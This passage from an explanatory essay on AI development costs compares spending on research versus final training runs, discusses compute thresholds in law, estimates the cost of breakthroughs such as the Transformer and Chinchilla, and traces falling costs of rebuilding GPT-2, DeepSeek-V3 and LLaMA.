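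MiniMax and Z.ai could learn a great deal from using the leaders' models and reading their published work, yet both still used most of their development compute for something other than final training runs. If that compute had gone only toward new discoveries, companies further behind should have needed much less of it. But Z.ai's share for final runs was only slightly above OpenAI's. Z.ai may have been trying to make its own discoveries, but it may also have needed experiments to get known methods to work.

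How rehearsals are classified therefore makes a large difference. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on rehearsals, so the table below shows the results for different assumed levels. Training here includes the final runs and some part of the remaining money, to cover the rehearsals and data creation that prepared for them.

| Part of the remaining money spent on preparation | OpenAI | Z.ai | MiniMax |
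|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 12% | 23% |
| A quarter | 32% | 34% | 42% |
| Half | 55% | 56% | 61% |
| Three quarters | 77% | 78% | 81% |

In the top row, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other development for every dollar on training. In the third row, training cost more than everything else combined. For training and preparation together to reach half of OpenAI's total, preparation would have to make up about 45% of the spending on other development.

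OpenAI's own accounts suggest that such a high proportion is possible. OpenAI listed $3 billion under training for 2024, six times the estimated cost of the final runs. The extra $2.5 billion may have gone to rehearsals, failed runs or models that OpenAI planned to release later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separated training from research, so Epoch AI added the two together to get a total of $5 billion for development compute. The final runs made up about a tenth of that total, while everything OpenAI listed as training made up 60%.

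One reason to count a rehearsal as research is that researchers often find at this stage that a promising idea stops helping on a larger model, and they drop it. A rehearsal can therefore show whether a method works at all, and once the result is public, other companies may not need to repeat the test. But when a company rehearses a run to find faults in its own software, the result is of little use to anyone else, and counting the rehearsal as research makes the next run look cheaper than it is. One rehearsal can serve both purposes, so even the company that paid for it might struggle to divide the cost between them.

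Somebody rebuilding an old model works at a size that the field understands well, and can afford to start again if the run fails. A company scaling up has to pay for test runs first. So if OpenAI had set out in 2024 to train a much larger model, even with a method it already knew, the cost of its past final runs would have been a poor guide to its budget.

Better records could narrow the uncertainty. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job they run, with its chip-hours, purpose, the person who started it, and the model and data involved. The companies would then sort the jobs into research that makes models more capable and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's invented example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing in normal times and 20% during an agreed slowdown.

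Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a slowdown, so they had to consider companies that would mislabel jobs on purpose. They think the basic version could not withstand this, but that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Logs like these would show how many chip-hours a company had spent on rehearsals, but someone would still have to decide whether to count rehearsals as research.

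### What legal thresholds count

The distinction matters in law because several governments have used the size of training runs to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter explained in a joint 2025 article that the usual way to measure this size is to add together the computing used in pretraining and post-training. President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, used this method.

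A total like that leaves out most of the computing behind the model. If GPT-4.5 cost about $370 million to train, its final run was around 7% of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. Much of the other 93% went to other models and to ideas for later ones, so not all of it counts toward GPT-4.5, but OpenAI needed some of it to learn how to train the model. Similarly, Anthropic could spend $6 billion in six months on things other than serving customers while most of the models it released stayed below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California and New York use.

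Some of the computing that the rules leave out contributes directly to a model's abilities. When a developer distils a large teacher model into a small student, the rules typically count the student's training but not the teacher's. The joint article gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A regulator looking only at the student's total would have missed the teacher's much larger one. The rules also omit reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning and can take a lot of computing to train.

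The European Union's AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, while Biden's order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained on an unusually large amount of synthetic data, generating that data took about a quarter of the pretraining budget.

Thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterward, and the measure is roughly comparable across companies. A rough measure may be good enough if the aim is only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. It becomes less reliable as developers move more of the work outside the final run, and as post-training gets better results from less computing. The joint article estimates that turning GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1 took OpenAI less than a tenth of the computing used to pretrain GPT-4o. The score on GPQA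 Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%.

Regulating the whole company would cover more than regulating only the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that limits on research computing would be effective because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Computing is also easier to check than most research inputs. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" in a statement quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. A limit on a company's research computing would apply to its experiments, teacher models and unreleased models, but the law would need to define research precisely enough that the company couldn't avoid the limit by relabeling a job.

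## What does a research breakthrough cost?

The Transformer took very little computing to discover. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues trained two versions on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The smaller took 12 hours and the larger took three and a half days.

Researchers built the Transformer to translate between languages. Most translation networks of the time read a sentence one word after another, and each step needed the result of the one before. The Transformer uses attention, a calculation that compares each word directly with the others, so chips can process a whole training sentence at once.

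To estimate the size of a run, Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the training time. For the larger model, this gives:

8 chips × 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 302,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

They gave no price. *SqueezeBERT* (2020), a paper about a small language model, reports that Amazon charged $24 an hour for a machine with eight V100s, the generation of Nvidia chip after the P100. That is $3 per chip-hour. A P100 probably cost less, so $3 is a rough upper limit.

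The 2017 paper also lists 18 variants of the smaller model, and the team trained separate models for German and French. If every variant took 12 hours, all of this comes to about 3,300 chip-hours. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a later Transformer, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts its pretraining at about 1.05 million H100-hours.

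| Training | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Transformer, 2017 | 96 | $3 | about $290 |
| Larger Transformer, 2017 | 672 | $3 | about $2,000 |
| All main runs in the 2017 paper | about 3,300 | $3 | about $10,000 |
| Pretraining of Olmo 3 32B | 1.05 million | $2 | about $2.1 million |

Pretraining this later model cost about 200 times as much as all the runs in the paper that introduced its design. The final run for GPT-4, at an estimated $40 million, cost about 4,000 times as much as the paper's runs. In this case, the discovery cost far less than the training that followed, which is the opposite of the usual claim.

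The discovery also immediately improved translation scores while reducing training compute. The larger model scored 41.8 from English to French on BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation quality. The best earlier system scored 41.29 by combining several networks, which took about 50 times as many FLOP to train as the larger model.

### The computing behind 36 innovations

The Transformer might have been a lucky exception. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements to pretraining to find out whether legal limits on computing would slow AI research. Each improvement was used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers had described their methods in detail. Most of the 36 are smaller than a breakthrough like the Transformer.

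For each breakthrough, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. The total included ablations, which are comparison runs in which researchers change or remove one part of a model to see whether it matters. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, since some ideas need little arithmetic but a lot of hardware.

Here are some of the results, with the cost of the same arithmetic on H100s at 30% utilization and $2 an hour:

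| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | Cost on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into common pieces of words | 9.0 × 10^18 | $17 |
| Transformer (2017) | Replaces word-by-word reading with attention | 4.0 × 10^19 | $75 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention faster, with the same result | 6.2 × 10^20 | $1,200 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance a model's size against its training data | 1.05 × 10^23 | $200,000 |
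| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Reduces the memory that attention needs | 1.56 × 10^23 | $290,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10^23 | $720,000 |

The individual figures are rough. By Vaswani and colleagues' method, the runs in the Transformer paper total about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly three times Barnett's total. That method assumes the chips ran close to top speed, so the two totals would agree if the chips actually ran at about a third of top speed.

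Even so, the totals are small. Half of the innovations each took less than about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost around $2,200 on H100s. Barnett's whole table adds up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or $2.8 million, which is half of what DeepSeek reported for training V3.

Barnett found that half of the innovations would still have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s would also have left about half possible. Barnett concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to dramatically slow progress in methods. The evidence for the hardware limit is weaker, because Barnett's table has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, including ten of the twelve that used the most FLOP.

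The compute used per innovation also rose steeply, which the averages don't show. Nine of the innovations took a negligible amount of arithmetic. Among the other 27, the FLOP per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14. Barnett put the yearly growth in compute per dollar at a factor of 1.3, so the cost in dollars roughly doubled every year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well over a thousand times as much as the Transformer. If the trend continued to 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, or about $1.9 million on H100s at the same price.

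The nine innovations with negligible FLOP could still be out of reach for a small lab. Most do the same calculation more efficiently, often by dividing it among many chips. Because the answer comes out the same, researchers don't have to train a whole model to check it, but they do need the chips. To test one such method, PTD-P, its inventors used hardware as fast as about 1,500 Nvidia A100s.

### What the papers leave out

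Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers chose to publish, and calls the totals a lower bound on the computing they used. The Transformer paper reports results for 18 model variants, but its note on who did what credits one author with testing "countless model variants". A more careful team might still have made the same discoveries with less computing than Barnett's totals.

A few projects have kept fuller records. *SqueezeBERT* puts the cost of renting computers for the whole project, including designs the researchers tried along the way, at about $100,000. Training the finished model again would cost $2,880, about 35 times less. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) describes a project that won a best-paper award at a leading language-processing conference. Training its model once was fairly cheap, but the research took 4,789 jobs and 9,998 days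 of GPU time. Some jobs crashed within three minutes, and others ran for nine days.

The most detailed record comes from Kyutai, a French lab that built Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) covers logs of 3,534 training runs. Of these, 1,472 failed because of bugs, bad settings or unsuitable designs. Kyutai stopped most of the failed runs early, so they used only about 10% of the project's computing. Successful runs that served only to compare designs and settings used much more, while the final runs used less than 4%.

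How much computing development took, relative to the final training run, depended on how new the work was. Moshi contains a fairly standard language model, and developing it took about 6.5 times as much computing as its final training run. The speech model, which had few precedents, took about 40 times as much as its own final run.

Kyutai then adapted the speech model to generate training data. The post-training stage of the original speech model had taken about 110 times as much computing as its final run, compared with about nine times for the adapted version. This is direct evidence that training takes less computing after a breakthrough, but the same team did both jobs and already had the software, so an outsider would probably have saved less.

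If the Transformer's development, including unreported experiments, took 40 times as much computing as the final run, as it did for Moshi's speech model, the cost would rise from $2,000 to $80,000. That is still only 4% of the cost of pretraining Olmo 3 32B. The pretraining cost also excludes experiments and failed runs, which Morrison and colleagues found took 82% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours spent on the whole Olmo 3 family. At $2 an hour, all those GPU-hours would cost nearly $17 million.

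Salaries make more difference. The Transformer paper has eight authors. If each cost Google $500,000 a year (an invented figure), six months of their work cost $2 million, or 200 times the estimate for the paper's training runs. By contrast, staff accounted for at most about half the cost of developing GPT-4 and similar models. Counting only the cost of chips can therefore make an early discovery look almost free.

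The Transformer's inventors also needed years of research training and the results of other people's work. They took attention from earlier translation networks and adapted another part of their design from image recognition. Barnett's method does not count that earlier work in the Transformer's cost. It also leaves out whole projects that failed, because the study started from methods that developers had adopted. If one project in twenty produces a lasting method, each success costs as much as twenty projects.

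### Chinchilla: hundreds of small runs and one large one

Some findings can't come from a single clever experiment. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind wanted to know how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text. A rule of thumb in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows the trade-off:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of words it processes. Doubling the number of parameters takes as much computing as doubling the number of tokens.

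In a 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra computing into larger models. But they extrapolated from the early part of many training runs, which made large models trained on little text look better than they were. Developers then built models that were too big for the amount of text used to train them.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They concluded that a model twice as large should be trained on twice as many tokens. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

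DeepMind then tested this on a large model, Chinchilla, using the same computing budget as for its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on about four times as much text. It beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

Training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule above. Barnett's figure for the study is only 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, so it must leave out that run. On H100s, the hundreds of smaller runs would cost about $200,000 and the Chinchilla run about $1.1 million. About 85% of the computing therefore went into testing the finding at full size.

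That $1.1 million is hard to classify as spending on either research or training, because the run both tested a prediction that might have been wrong, as Kaplan's had been, and gave DeepMind a record-setting model. Other developers got the result almost for free, since they only had to read the paper and change two numbers in their plans, but they still had to pay for their own training runs.

### Gains that grow with scale

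A large test can also show how much a discovery helps. Researchers often measure this as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs ten times as much computing as a new one to reach the same performance, the gain is 10. In many estimates, researchers assume the gain is the same for small and large models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, a leading type of language network before 2017, with different amounts of computing. Then they fitted a curve to the best results for each type, where C is the training FLOP and loss measures how badly the model predicts text:

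LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss shrinks faster for the Transformer as C grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's gain is proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power of about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

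In a small-scale comparison, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9, which rose to 29 at a lower loss. They estimated a gain of about 77 at the amounts of computing typical of 2017, and extrapolated to a gain of 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of 2023.

The last number is uncertain because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and nobody has trained an LSTM at the 2023 scale to check it. More careful tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. Their estimate for all improvements in method combined was 3,360, but it ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported than the exact size of that advantage, since an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

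An earlier estimate gave the Transformer a much smaller share of the progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed published results for 231 models and estimated that the Transformer provided a 7.2-fold gain (95% range 3.3 to 45.7), out of a total gain of about 22,000-fold from better methods between 2014 and 2023. Because gains multiply, they calculated the Transformer's share from logarithms, which gave about 20%. Gundlach and colleagues put the share at 72%, using a 352-fold gain out of a total of 3,360-fold.

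Most of the difference comes from the estimates of the gain itself. The smaller total explains some of it, but a gain of 352 would still be about 59% of a total of 22,000. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, the Transformer reduces the loss by a fixed percentage at every scale, so its gain rises only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. They warned that some innovations might depend on scale and that the Transformer could be worth more than they had measured if it made larger training runs productive. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it did make larger runs productive.

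The cost of a breakthrough can be hard to separate from the cost of training. In 2017, a few thousand dollars' worth of computing was enough to show that the Transformer was better at translation, but developers needed later, much larger runs to learn that its advantage would keep growing. They also needed those runs to build their products.

Another design might not give such an early sign. Suppose a new network's advantage over the Transformer grew with computing as quickly as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, but it only overtook the Transformer at 10^22 FLOP. It would look worse in every smaller experiment, and most labs would drop it. At 10^24 FLOP, it would match a Transformer trained with about six times as much computing, but a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.9 million on H100s. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such methods exist. If they do, some of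 the failures missing from Barnett's totals may have been good ideas that nobody tested on a large enough model.

Small tests can also make an idea look too good. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but hurt large ones. On the other hand, Forethought argues that ideas whose gains grow with scale become easier to find as computing power grows. A discovery that needs an expensive test today may therefore need only an ordinary one in a few years. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would be so much better than an LSTM that researchers would notice.

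Anyone who copies such a method also needs a lot of computing power to get the full benefit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about a decade of better methods made training with 10^16 FLOP only about 20 times more efficient, which is less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would give over ten years. At the scale of the leading models of 2023, the same methods made training thousands of times more efficient.

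## How cheaply can an existing model be rebuilt?

In April 2025 OpenAI published a discussion between Altman and three of the people who had trained GPT-4.5. Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch, a model that had originally taken hundreds of people. Alex Paino, who led the machine learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, said it would probably take five to ten. He said OpenAI had more or less done it already. While working on GPT-4.5, it had trained GPT-4o, a GPT-4-class model, using much of what came out of the larger project, and that run had needed far fewer people.

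Daniel Selsam, another of the researchers, thought that just knowing somebody else has done something makes it immensely easier to do. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after the first one did. A team that knows the goal is reachable doesn't have to pay to find that out. When its training run goes wrong, it can look for a mistake instead of wondering whether the idea was bad.

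Paino's answer was a guess about OpenAI's own staff. Those five to ten people would start with OpenAI's training software, its data, and a data center that other people run. An outside team would have to build or buy all of that. The guess also covers only the number of people, not the cost of chips.

### Two attempts at GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is the best-documented example of chip costs, because people have been rebuilding it since OpenAI announced it in February 2019. OpenAI reportedly trained the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, or 5,376 chip-hours. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* put the cloud price at $12,902 to $43,008. The higher figure uses Google's full rate of $8 per chip-hour, and the lower one uses $2.40, the rate for chips that Google could take back at any time.

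OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2, fearing misuse, so anyone who wanted it had to train it. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University did so in 2019 with no previous experience of language modelling. OpenAI had not released its training data or explained in detail how it cleaned the text, and the students got no useful answer when they wrote to ask questions. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried.

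The students' rebuild of GPT-2 used about $50,000 worth of computing, slightly more than the top estimate for OpenAI's own run. So in the year GPT-2 came out, rebuilding it saved nothing on the final training run. The students did save on research, since they already knew which network to build, how large to make it and roughly what to train it on.

Connor Leahy, a computer science student in Munich, tried the same thing a little earlier and got a much worse model. Leahy spent about 200 hours on it, according to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, and trained for around a week on a Google machine more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. In a follow-up post, *Addendum*, Leahy published scores that OpenAI had helped to check. Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29 on three standard tests of text prediction, where lower is better, compared with 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 for OpenAI's.

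Leahy blamed the training setup and its settings. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had to guess how quickly the model should learn at each stage and how to join separate documents. He also used a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, because the usual one did not fit in the chips' memory. He believed that he had since found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

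Both projects used chips that Google provided, and neither had OpenAI's code. But the Brown students started from the code of Grover, a similar model by other researchers, and barely changed its settings. That probably explains much of the difference, because those settings had already worked for a model of this kind. Leahy had the published method and plenty of computing power, but he made mistakes in details that the GPT-2 paper left out, and these held his model back.

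### From $43,000 to $43

The training run itself has become much cheaper since then. Most of the well-known rebuilds come from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla. His July 2024 rebuild of GPT-2 took 24 hours on one machine with eight H100 chips and cost $672, according to Best of AI's summary, *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, a small, free set of programs for training a chatbot. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that 12 hours of training on the same kind of machine, at about $24 an hour, produced a model slightly better than GPT-2.

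By January 2026 Karpathy had cut this to just over three hours, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* records further improvements up to March.

| Date | Training time | Price of the machine per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI's original) | 168 hours on 32 TPU v3s | $256 | $43,008 |
| July 2024 | 24 hours on 8 H100s | $28 | $672 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours on 8 H100s | $24 | $288 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours on 8 H100s | $24 | $73 |
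| March 2026 | 1.80 hours on 8 H100s | $24 | $43 |

In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, Karpathy calculates that the cost fell about 600-fold from 2019 to January 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. The starting price of $43,008 is the high estimate. A two-hour run now costs $48 at the full rate, and Karpathy estimates on the nanochat project page that it could cost about $15 on chips that the owner can take back. The cost has fallen nearly 900-fold whether the high estimate is compared with the full rate or the low estimate with the cheaper rate.

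These prices cover only the training time for one successful run, not testing the model, preparing the data or running the experiments that led to the recipe. Karpathy did many of those experiments on a much smaller model that trains in about five minutes, and found that some ideas that worked there failed on larger models. But anyone can now download the finished recipe, rent one machine and start the run with a single command, so training a model like GPT-2 is cheap and uncomplicated now that the research exists.

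The description "as good as GPT-2" is only approximate, however. Karpathy's target is GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, which is 0.2565. When he ran one version of the recipe seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven models fell short.

Whether a rebuilt model matches the original can also depend on the test. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) describes home-made models that predict unseen text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but do worse after both are trained further to follow instructions. Thomas suspected that the cause was the amount of training text, because OpenAI had apparently used far more than later theory recommends.

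### Chips, methods and data

*Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy's write-up of the January run, attributes the result to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not say how much each contributed. The speed of the chips allows a rough division of the credit.

Google rates the TPU v3 at 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed, OpenAI's 32 chips could have performed 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in a week. Karpathy's eight H100s could have performed 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP in the 3.04 hours of the January run, about 1/27 as many. Better methods, software and data, along with any improvement in utilization, must account for that factor of 27. The remaining factor of about 21 in the 589-fold fall in cost comes from cheaper computation.

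| Period | Total fall in cost | From cheaper arithmetic | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to July 2024 | 64-fold | 18-fold | 3.5-fold |
| July 2024 to January 2026 | 9.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 7.9-fold |
| 2019 to January 2026 | 589-fold | 21-fold | 27-fold |

The figure of 27 doesn't depend on any price, but the figure of 21 depends on what OpenAI paid for chips in 2019, which nobody outside the company knows. If the chips cost $2.40 an hour, the 21 falls to about 6.

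Up to 2024, most of the saving came from the chips, which fits the explanation in 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Since then, almost all of it has come from elsewhere. The 2024 rebuild used GPT-2's own design, but the 2026 model is a different network that only has to score as well as GPT-2, so Karpathy could bring in years of improvements at once. The change therefore doesn't mean that methods suddenly improved in 2024.

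The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, more cleanly measures the effect of better methods alone. Entrants train a small GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy on the same text and the same kind of machine, and the fastest time wins. Between May 2024 and May 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 3, a 15-fold gain without cheaper chips or new data. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, counts 77 records up to March 2026. Karpathy took many of nanochat's improvements from one of the contest's code bases, but not all of the methods there worked in a larger model, so the 15-fold gain may not carry over in full.

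Data is harder to separate, but the last few nanochat records show how much it can matter. In February and March 2026 the training time fell from 3.04 hours to 1.80 in four steps:

| Main change | Training time afterward |
|---|---|
| Using 8-bit numbers | 2.91 hours |
| Processing twice as much text before each adjustment | 2.76 hours |
| A new dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix | 2.02 hours |
| Improvements that an AI system found by itself | 1.80 hours |

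The new dataset, ClimbMix, saved 0.74 of the 1.24 hours, more than the other three steps together, though Karpathy also made the model slightly smaller at that step. He had already tried several other datasets, and all of them had made the results worse. According to nanochat, another user discovered that ClimbMix helped. Anyone rebuilding the model can now switch to it by changing a file name, but someone had to test the candidate datasets first.

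The 21-fold gain from chips over seven years works out to about 1.55-fold a year, close to the 1.49-fold that Epoch AI reports for recent hardware. The 27-fold gain from everything else is only 1.6-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues' estimate for better methods between 2014 and 2023 is equivalent to about threefold. GPT-2's small size may explain the gap, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest improvements in method save more in larger training runs. If so, the cost of rebuilding a large model falls faster than the cost of rebuilding GPT-2 has.

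### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The most famous low training cost for a large model is DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost of training on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
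|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These numbers are plausible, though some people doubted them. Pretraining needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the rule of thumb given earlier. The chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the reported time with 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek needed 35% of their top 16-bit speed. It also did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different calculation and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is close to the reported total.

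V3 was also cheaper to train than similar models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. Training Llama took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chip, 11 times as many hours as V3. At $2 an hour, that would have cost $62 million.

But DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training run, and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The post-training took so few hours partly because V3 learned from the outputs of another DeepSeek model, R1, whose training is not in the total either. The total also excludes salaries. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up 22.6% of development compute at MiniMax and 9.6% at OpenAI. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, the computing to develop V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek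 has not published its share, so this is only a rough indication.

The rent was also hypothetical. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out that DeepSeek did not rent the servers and that this was not its only training run. Buying 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, at the round figure of $30,000 used earlier for each chip and its share of the server and network.

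The paper came out in December 2024, but the figure became famous a month later, when DeepSeek released R1 and technology shares fell sharply. Many people mistook $5.6 million, the cost of one training run for V3, for the cost of all DeepSeek's work, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on research, data centers and staff. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That was a fair criticism of how people were using the number, but DeepSeek had already said that it excluded those costs.

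Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more useful comparison in an essay reposted on LessWrong as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, where he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". Comparing one final run with another shrinks the gap from a factor of hundreds to perhaps five, and Anthropic had trained its model at least nine months earlier. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his figure is in line with the later one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

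Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with GPT-4 gives a rough idea of how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance falls for large models. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million, which would be perhaps $80 million at the cloud prices DeepSeek used for its own figure. V3 came 21 months later, was at least as good, and cost a fourteenth of that $80 million, so the cost fell about 4.5-fold a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the rate one would expect if methods improved threefold a year and chips 1.5-fold.

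Anyone who wants a model of V3's quality doesn't have to pay even the $5.6 million, because DeepSeek released the trained parameters for download.

### The price of training and the price of use

Prices for using models have fallen even faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of having a model answer the test questions, so it isn't a direct measure of what training costs.

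Making a model cheaper to run can make it more expensive to train. The computing needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so developers often build a smaller model and train it on more text to make up for its size. Suppose a model half the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla could match it after training on 4 trillion tokens (an invented figure). It would cost about half as much to run, but training it would take 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, over 40% more than Chinchilla took.

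Reasoning models can cost less to train and more to use. Epoch AI estimates that they need much less pretraining, but they write far more text for each answer, and the customer pays for all of it. Companies may also accept smaller profits to compete, which lowers the price of use without making training cheaper. A 13-fold fall in the price of answers is therefore no reason to expect a rebuild to cost a thirteenth as much next year.

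### When part of the recipe is missing

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are favourable cases because GPT-2 is very old and DeepSeek-V3's developer published an unusually detailed account of it. A more typical paper describes the network but not the training data. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how this omission made it harder to rebuild LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in early 2023.

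Meta's paper described each of LLaMA's seven sources of text in about a paragraph. It did not identify the five web snapshots Meta had used or give details of the filter that picked out the better pages. Weber and colleagues chose their own snapshots, trained their own filter and adjusted it until they had about as much web text as Meta. They collected 1.2 trillion tokens in total and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion of them.

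The rebuild scored 4.1 points below Meta's model of the same size on HELM, a broad set of language tests. The two did about equally well on tests where they wrote out an answer, but the rebuild fell behind on tests scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong answers.

Weber and colleagues suspect that differences between their data and Meta's affected the result, but their hardware may also have hurt it. They trained on 3,072 older V100 chips in a government supercomputer, which lack a number format that modern training recipes rely on. They had to make the model learn more slowly than Meta's to keep the run stable, and they had to build standard software for the machine themselves. Even with Meta's data, they could not have followed its recipe exactly.

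The people who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 started with less information. DeepMind presented this model, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, in late 2020. Outsiders knew only the broad design. The network used attention, went directly from sets of related protein sequences to a structure, and had a component that gives consistent results however the protein is rotated. DeepMind had not yet published the exact network, how it scored errors during training, or its other training methods.

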